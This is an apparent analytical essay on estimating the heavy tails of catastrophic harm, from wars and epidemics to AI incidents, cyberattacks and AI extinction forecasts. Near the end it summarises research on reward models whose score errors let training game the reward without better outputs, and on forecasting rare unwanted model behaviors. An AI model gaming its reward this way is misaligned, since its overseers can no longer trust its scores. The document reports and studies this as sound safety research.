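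Corral offers a better theoretical reason to expect a power law. In a simple branching model, where each case infects a random number of others, the final size of an epidemic has a power-law tail with α = 1/2 when each case infects exactly one other on average. Efforts to contain a large epidemic push this average down towards one, which might leave many large epidemics near that value. Corral calls the model highly idealized and does not count it as evidence about the data.

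### A second epidemic record

Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) assembled a larger record of 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945 in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*. They fitted a generalized Pareto distribution to the 151 most intense and found ξ = 1.40, or α = 0.71. The usual formula gives a standard error of about 0.2, so the 95 percent confidence interval for ξ runs from just above 1 to about 1.8.

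This α is close to Cirillo and Taleb's 0.62 but describes a different quantity. Marani and colleagues measured intensity, which is deaths per year divided by world population. They chose it partly because it has no upper bound. An epidemic that killed half of humanity in a month would have an intensity of 6,000 per thousand per year. Two epidemics with equal death tolls can therefore have very different intensities if one lasted much longer. The agreement gives some support to a very heavy tail, but Marani and colleagues do not compare the GPD with a lognormal in their article.

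The estimates also depend heavily on how often epidemics occur. Marani and colleagues use the same tail throughout, but their expected time between epidemics as intense as the Spanish flu rises from 91 years when that pandemic struck to about 400 years now, because their record has fewer new epidemics per year in recent decades. In a conference abstract earlier in 2021, they estimated that a pandemic killing most of humanity would recur in less than 12,000 years, assuming that a vaccine takes a year. This extrapolates the curve by a factor of roughly 100, since the Spanish flu, the most intense epidemic in their data, killed 5.7 people per thousand per year.

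### Extrapolating wars to human extinction

In *Only the Dead*, the political scientist Bear Braumoeller fitted a power law to battle deaths. Vasco Grilo's forum post *Can a war cause human extinction* quotes the resulting odds as 1 in 200 that a war is at least twice as deadly as the Second World War, and 3 in 10,000 that it kills at least 8 billion people. These odds are per war and count only combatants. They apply once a war has passed 1,000 battle deaths, as the Mershon Center's *What's preventing next world war* explains. Clauset's data include 95 wars in about 180 years, and at that rate 3 in 10,000 per war is about 0.016 percent per year.

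The two probabilities imply an α of about 0.5. At that value, nearly a third of the wars with at least 8 billion deaths would have at least 80 billion, so the model clearly does not describe wars at that scale. The dual distribution limits deaths to the world population but is no more informative about extinction. Under Cirillo and Taleb's fit, half of the wars that killed more than 90 percent of humanity would kill more than 99.9 percent. That result comes from the logarithm in the transformation rather than from data on past wars.

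Grilo argued that the power law greatly overstates the risk and modelled something else, the share of the world's population that dies in war each year. The estimates below are in different units and rest on different data:

| Estimate | Quantity modelled | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Braumoeller, power law | Battle deaths in a whole war | 3 in 10,000 per war |
| Stephen Clare, using Braumoeller's odds | Battle deaths in a whole war | 0.0124% per year |
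| Grilo, power law, 1816–2014 | Share of population killed in a year | 0.0122% per year |
| Grilo, median of 100 fits, 1816–2014 | Share of population killed in a year | 6.36 × 10^(−14) per year |
| Grilo, power law, 32 worst years of 1400–2000 | Share of population killed in a year | 8.98 × 10^(−12) per year |

For the fourth row, Grilo fitted 111 types of distribution to the worst tenth of years and took the median of the 100 best fits. But among 102 distributions that fitted about equally well, the annual extinction risk ranged from zero to 15.7 percent, and five gave more than 1 percent. If each of the 102 is equally likely to be the right model, the annual probability of extinction is the mean of their estimates. Those five alone bring the mean to at least about 0.05 percent, which is billions of times the median.

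Which model gives the higher estimate depends on the data. With the 1816–2014 data, the power law gave 0.0122 percent per year and the GPD gave zero. When Grilo repeated the calculation with conflict deaths since 1400, the power law gave zero and the GPD gave 0.035 percent, though Grilo judged that GPD a poor fit. In comments Grilo published with the first post, Clauset said that "these calculations are fun, but they are not science".

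Using years instead of wars also makes the sample look larger than it is. The worst tenth of years between 1816 and 2014 is about 20 years, and 12 of them belong to the two world wars. Similarly, the deadliest of the 32 years behind the last row come from the Thirty Years' War (1618–1648), so that sample may amount to little more than one war, although Grilo considered 32 points enough for a reliable estimate. Years from a single war tend to have similar death rates, which makes the tail look steep. The fit implies an α of between 4 and 5, against 0.53 for whole wars. The Thirty Years' War leads the list only because Grilo scaled up the early records to allow for missing conflicts, using rough guesses from Peter Brecke, who compiled the records. Without that correction, the worst years are those of the world wars.

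## Estimating the tail of AI-caused harm

The MIT AI Incident Tracker, a database that classifies reports of harm involving AI, rates severity in grades, whereas records of wars and epidemics contain death tolls. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analyses the tracker's export of 10 June 2026, which covers 1,498 incidents. Each incident has ratings from 0 to 5 for ten types of harm, with separate ratings for direct, indirect and inferred harm. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents have a rating of 1 and only 10 have a rating of 5.

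Hill's formula needs amounts, but these ratings only give an order. If an analyst applies it anyway to the ten incidents rated 5, with a rating of 4 as the threshold, every ratio is 5/4 and α̂ is 4.5. If each grade instead stood for a tenfold increase in losses, α̂ would be 0.43, and the data provide no basis for choosing between the two codings.

Giudici and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring how unevenly incidents are spread over the grades. One of their indices is highest for environmental harm, which they suggest may deserve closer examination. The index is high because the tracker contains almost no serious environmental harm, so the high value is not evidence of a heavy tail. Environmental harm scores 0.461, and the index would be 0.462 if every incident had the same grade for direct, indirect and inferred harm. Environmental harm also has the lowest direct ratings of the ten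 types.

The selection of incidents would bias the estimate even with better units. MIT warns that the underlying reports are voluntary and that a language model assigns the classifications. If an incident ten times as large is twice as likely to reach the database, the chance of inclusion grows with size x as x^0.3, and the α of the recorded incidents is 0.3 below the true one. A true α of 1.2 (finite mean) would then be estimated as 0.9 (infinite mean). The bias disappears only at sizes where reporting is complete.

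AI systems also change while the data accumulate. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, 2026) estimate that incidents per unit of AI use fell by about 80 percent between 2023 and 2025, though they consider the data too noisy for strong conclusions. Over roughly the same period, the worst losses rose, from a refund policy that a chatbot invented in 2022 to the tens of millions of dollars in contracts that a solar company, in a 2025 lawsuit, claimed to have lost because of AI search results. The researchers see this rise as a sign that the tail is thickening. The evidence is weak, because their index of incidents also doubled every year, and more incidents produce a larger maximum even if the tail stays the same. At α = 1, the typical maximum is proportional to the number of incidents.

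They also report that the length of tasks AI agents can complete doubles about every four months. A record long enough to include many extreme events would therefore mostly cover obsolete systems.

### What a good dataset would give

Suppose that none of these problems existed and the record contained 25 independent AI incidents that each killed more than 8,000 people. Suppose also that the tail above 8,000 were an exact power law and α̂ were 1. Estimating the risk of human extinction, at about 8 billion deaths, would require extrapolating to a million times the threshold.

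The estimate of α is 1, with a standard error of 1/√25, or 0.2, so the 95 percent interval runs from 0.61 to 1.39. At the central estimate, one in a million incidents above the threshold would be at least a million times the threshold size. At the ends of the interval, the chance is about 2 in 10,000 and 4 in a billion, which differ by a factor of 50,000.

To keep the 95 percent range within a factor of ten either way, the number of tail events has to be about

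k = (1.96 · α · log₁₀ R)²

where R is the size of the extrapolation. With α = 1 and R = 1,000,000, that is about 140 disasters with more than 8,000 deaths each. A threshold of 8 deaths would make the events easier to find, but the extrapolation would then be a billionfold and the requirement would rise to about 310.

Even these numbers depend on the power law holding across the whole range. If the local exponent started at 1 and rose by 0.1 with every tenfold increase in size, the true chance of a millionfold event would be about 60 times smaller than the extrapolated one. A sample of 25 events would rarely reveal a change that gradual.

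### Borrowing a tail from another hazard

Since no such dataset exists, one option is to use a lookalike distribution, a severity distribution taken from a better-recorded hazard. Perrier (2025) proposes two versions in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, using the example of a warehouse where an AI-driven robot takes over picking goods.

In one version, the analyst starts with a distribution fitted to conventional robots and adds a small probability ε of an extreme failure, whose size follows a generalized Pareto distribution:

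F(t) = (1 − ε) · F_conventional(t) + ε · F_extreme(t)

Experts choose ε and the tail parameter ξ, and revise them as data from the AI system arrive. The heavy tail is therefore an assumption, and the result depends mostly on the choice of ξ. The chance that an extreme failure causes a loss more than a million times the scale parameter is 4 in a trillion at ξ = 0.5 and 8 in 100,000 at ξ = 1.5. Raising ε tenfold raises the overall probability only tenfold. Revising ξ, the more important parameter, is also slow. If ε is 1 in 10,000, it takes about 10,000 uses to see one extreme failure, and estimating ξ takes dozens of such failures.

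The other version assumes that the AI system initially behaves like the one it replaces, for example with a Weibull distribution of picking times, and refits the parameters to new data. Refitting can't give a Weibull a power-law tail, so the analyst would have to notice a poor fit and switch to another family of distributions. Ordinary delays can reveal a poor fit in the body of the distribution but contain little information about the tail. Both versions are reasonable for comparing the usual costs of a workflow with and without AI, which is Perrier's main use for them.

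Cyberattacks are a closer match for some AI harms. In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) wanted to estimate the tail of cyber catastrophes, but only 24 were on record over 30 years. So they used a language model to search insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 for smaller events with at least two victims, and found more than 150. Because insured losses do not match economic losses, they measured each event's size by its number of victims, weighted to adjust for the number of claims they had from each year.

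The paper reports an exponent of 1.74 for the density, so α is 0.74 and the fitted tail has no finite mean. But it uses the density exponent instead of α when it gives the relative chance of an event ten times as large, which it prints as 10^(−1.74) ≈ 0.183. The value 0.183 is correct, but it equals 10^(−0.74), so a tenfold increase in size makes an event about 5.5 times rarer, not the 55 times that the printed exponent implies.

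Henderson and colleagues then refitted the power law to 10,000 resampled datasets and calculated how often to expect events larger than the 2023 MOVEit breach, the largest in their data:

| Size relative to MOVEit | Loss if MOVEit cost $2 billion | Average wait in years | Standard deviation in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | $2 billion | 4 | 3 |
| 10 times | $20 billion | 28 | 40 |
| 100 times | $200 billion | 206 | 621 |
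| 250 times | $500 billion | 474 | 1,904 |
| 1,000 times | $2 trillion | 906 | 4,486 |

They value a MOVEit-sized event at $2 billion and conclude that a $200 billion loss would occur about once in 206 years, averaged across their fits, with a standard deviation three times as large. The average annual probability across those fits must be higher than 1 in 206, because the average of reciprocals exceeds the reciprocal of the average. With such a wide spread, it could be several times higher.

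The last row looks wrong. In an average of many power laws, the steepest have the longest return periods and dominate more as size increases, so the mean must grow at least as fast between 250 and 1,000 as between 100 and 250. That gives at least 1,670 years, not 906.

The fit doesn't rule out a lognormal distribution, which did slightly better on average, though not significantly. Henderson and colleagues kept the power law because they wanted a worst case. Victim counts are also an imprecise measure of loss. The CrowdStrike outage had the largest estimated economic loss but ranks third by weighted victims.

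For AI, a bigger problem is that the claims end in 2024. Trout and colleagues describe a 2026 model, Claude Mythos Preview, that can find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser without human help. Anyone who applies a tail fitted to earlier attacks is assuming that this capability makes no difference to the largest attacks.

The estimate also depends on which hazard the exponent is borrowed from. Under a simple power law, the chance that an event past the threshold is at least a million times the threshold is about 1 in 1,500 with the war exponent of 0.53, 1 in 5,200 with the epidemic exponent of 0.62, and 1 in 28,000 with the cyber exponent. A borrowed exponent gives only the shape of the tail, so the analyst still needs to know how often AI incidents pass the threshold.

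### Deriving the tail from a threshold

Researchers could derive an exponent from a theory of how AI disasters happen instead of borrowing one. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) models an AI system that is safe until some parameter, such as computing power, crosses a critical value. The system then jumps to a new state and causes harm. If d is how far the parameter is past the critical value, then near that value the size of the jump is proportional to either d^(−m) or d^m, and harm is that size raised to the power p. The paper treats the two formulas together, but they give harm distributions with very different tails.

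With d^(−m), harm grows without limit as d approaches zero. Harm exceeds y when d is smaller than a constant times y^(−1/(mp)). If the parameter has a positive probability density just past the critical value, the chance of landing in so narrow a band is proportional to its width, so

P(Y > y) ≈ C · y^(−1/(mp))

This is a power law with α = 1/(mp), almost regardless of how the parameter is distributed. For m = 1/2 and p = 1, α = 2.

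With d^m, harm exceeds y only when d is larger than a constant times y^(1/(mp)). Extreme harm now requires an extreme value of the parameter d, so the tail of harm depends on how d is distributed. If d is exponential, the tail of harm is Weibull, which is not a power law. If d has a power-law tail with exponent β, harm has one with exponent β/(mp). Perrier's main example, a "fold" with m = 1/2, has this form, so it produces a power-law tail in harm only if d already has one.

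The theorem in the paper mixes the two cases. It assumes that the distance d needed for harm above y shrinks to zero as y grows, which is true for d^(−m), but then uses a formula in which that distance grows. The paper also equates ξ with 1/(mp), but the case that produces a power law has ξ = mp. At m = 1/2 and p = 1, the correct ξ is 0.5, which gives a finite mean, while the paper's formula would give 2 and an infinite mean.

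The d^(−m) case is hard to believe as a description of AI. It implies that a system barely past the critical value does the most damage, and that the damage falls as the system moves further past it. Harm also can't grow without limit, since the population is finite. Perrier doesn't specify what the parameter is, so nobody can measure m or p.

### A war exponent and an AI extinction estimate

In a forum exchange, Vasco Grilo used a tail exponent for war deaths to challenge Michael Dickens's forecast of AI extinction risk. Dickens had offered an off-the-cuff 20 percent chance of superintelligent AI within ten years and a 30 percent chance that AI causes extinction. Grilo multiplied these to get a 6 percent chance of extinction within the decade. Taking 1.60 as a typical exponent for war deaths, he reasoned that a loss of 10 percent of the population should be 10^1.60, or about 40, times as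 likely as a loss of everyone, which would give it an impossible probability of 239 percent.

The 1.60 comes from *How bad could a war get*, which gives it as the mean of published estimates between 1.35 and 1.74. That post defines the exponent by P(x) ∝ x^(−α) and states that the mean is infinite when α is below 2, so 1.60 is a density exponent and the tail exponent is 0.60. With 0.60, a loss of at least 10 percent is only about four times as likely as extinction, and the 239 percent figure falls to 24 percent. The post may have contributed to the mistake because it also explains that an event twice as large is 2^α times less likely, which is correct for the density at an exact size but not for the chance of exceeding that size.

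Dickens rejected the power law itself, without noticing the error. In the scenario he considered most likely, superintelligent AI kills either everyone or no one. He put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing 10 percent of the population at around 1 in 1,000, far below his estimate for extinction. Grilo replied that a loss of at least 10 percent includes extinction and so can't be less likely than extinction. That is true but consistent with Dickens's view, which implies a chance of about 6.1 percent for a loss of at least 10 percent and 6 percent for extinction.

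A tail of that kind has a lump at the end:

P(X ≥ x) = q + (1 − q) · S(x)

Here q is the chance of the all-or-nothing outcome and S(x) is the tail of every other AI harm. Data on smaller incidents can help estimate S(x), but they contain no direct information about q. A tail exponent is therefore relevant to extinction only if extinction would be an unusually large version of an ordinary AI accident, rather than the result of a different process. The corrected 24 percent doesn't settle which it would be, because it was calculated by assuming a single power law.

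Grilo also fitted a power law to forecasts of small AI catastrophes on Metaculus, a forecasting site, and got a 0.004 percent chance of extinction from an AI malfunction before 2100. *Probability of AI caused disaster* describes similar forecasting questions, including one on the prediction site Manifold about an AI disaster with $1 billion in damage, where each death counts as $10 million. On that scale, extinction is 80 million times the $1 billion threshold.

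Two forecasts are enough to determine a power law. Suppose forecasters gave an 80 percent chance to a malfunction of at least a given size and 25 percent to one at least a hundred times as large. If malfunctions occur independently, the expected numbers of malfunctions above these two thresholds are 1.61 and 0.29, which gives α = 0.37. The chance of an event at least a million times larger than the second threshold is then about 1 in 610. If the second forecast were 20 percent instead of 25, that chance would be about 1 in 1,700. The fit extrapolates from opinions about moderate accidents to a probability of extinction without adding any data.

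Dickens objected that even someone 99 percent confident in Grilo's model should get most of their estimate of extinction risk from other models. A 1 percent weight on his own 6 percent estimate contributes 0.06 percent, which is 15 times Grilo's entire estimate. Grilo thought power laws tend to overstate extinction risk because real tails usually fall faster at the extreme. That may be true of wars, but it doesn't answer someone who expects extra probability to be concentrated at the extreme.

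### Pricing scenarios instead of extrapolating

Insurers already estimate losses from events that have never happened. Under a US terrorism insurance program, the government gives them a detailed hypothetical attack, such as a car bomb that spreads radioactive material over part of Atlanta, and asks what they would have to pay. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) proposes doing this repeatedly for AI. An agency writes a scenario, and underwriters estimate its probability and its losses. The agency combines these estimates with evidence from real events, publishes the result and writes the next scenario. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) calls on the federal government to run such an exercise for the most severe AI risks.

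A scenario-based estimate avoids extending a curve by a factor of a million, and it can include an all-or-nothing outcome as its own scenario. The loss estimate is also fairly reliable, since insurers know which buildings and workers they cover. The probability is much harder to estimate. In the terrorism exercise, insurers mainly estimate losses. The probability of a bomb on a particular corner at 11 in the morning is practically zero, so underwriters would have to price a whole class of similar attacks, and the result would depend on how broadly they defined that class.

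Scenarios nobody has thought of are missing from the total. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge this by dividing events into observed, imagined and unimagined, and they expect repeated rounds to shrink the unimagined group. Their model also assumes that the mean loss is finite and that a moment-generating function supplies the other moments. An unbounded power law has no finite moments of order α or above, so the model excludes the heavy tails that make catastrophes hard to price.

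Trout and colleagues also recommend using catastrophe scenarios, because models based on past claims lag behind the technology. They think coverage for AI agents could reach billions of dollars per company by 2030, but expect private insurers to offer virtually none for societal-scale losses above $50 billion. Part of the reason is that losses could be correlated. Three companies supply the AI models behind more than 80 percent of deployments, so one defect could hit thousands of policyholders at once. Those claims would be closer to one event than to thousands in a tail estimate.

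A limit on the payout makes an uncertain tail far more manageable. Take the imagined sample of 25 events again, now measured in dollars, and a policy that covers losses between the threshold u and 1,000u. The expected payment for an event above the threshold is

u · (1000^(1−α) − 1)/(1 − α)

Over the 95 percent interval for α, this runs from 2.4u to 36u, a factor of 15 instead of 50,000. An insurer can manage an error of that size by charging more or covering less. Governments or the victims usually bear the losses beyond the limit.

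### Tails that developers can sample

Some tails in AI are much easier to study, because developers can generate as many observations as their computing budget allows. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones and colleagues estimated the probability that each query in a sample would elicit an unwanted behavior from a model. They converted each probability p to the score −ln(−ln p), and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the survival function at the ten highest scores. Extending the line predicts the highest probability among a much larger set of queries. This amounts to assuming that 1/(−ln p) has a power-law tail, so the method is closely related to Hill's.

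The forecasts worked for up to about a thousand times as many queries as the sample contained. Using only ten observations is less of a problem here than it would be with a disaster record, because the extrapolation is shorter, the model stays the same, and researchers can check a forecast by running more queries.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso applied Hill plots to reward models, which score a language model's outputs during training. If the errors in those scores have a heavy tail, training can reach very high scores without improving the outputs, even with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Kwa and colleagues found no clear heavy tail in the reward models of that time. However, the zero point of a reward score is arbitrary, and Hill's estimate changes when a constant is added to the data.

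The size of the harm depends on what people and other systems do after the model answers. Neither quantity measures this, and more sampling from the model can't either. For example, someone may do nothing with a dangerous answer to a query that was likely to produce one, while a rare answer may reach someone able to kill thousands.
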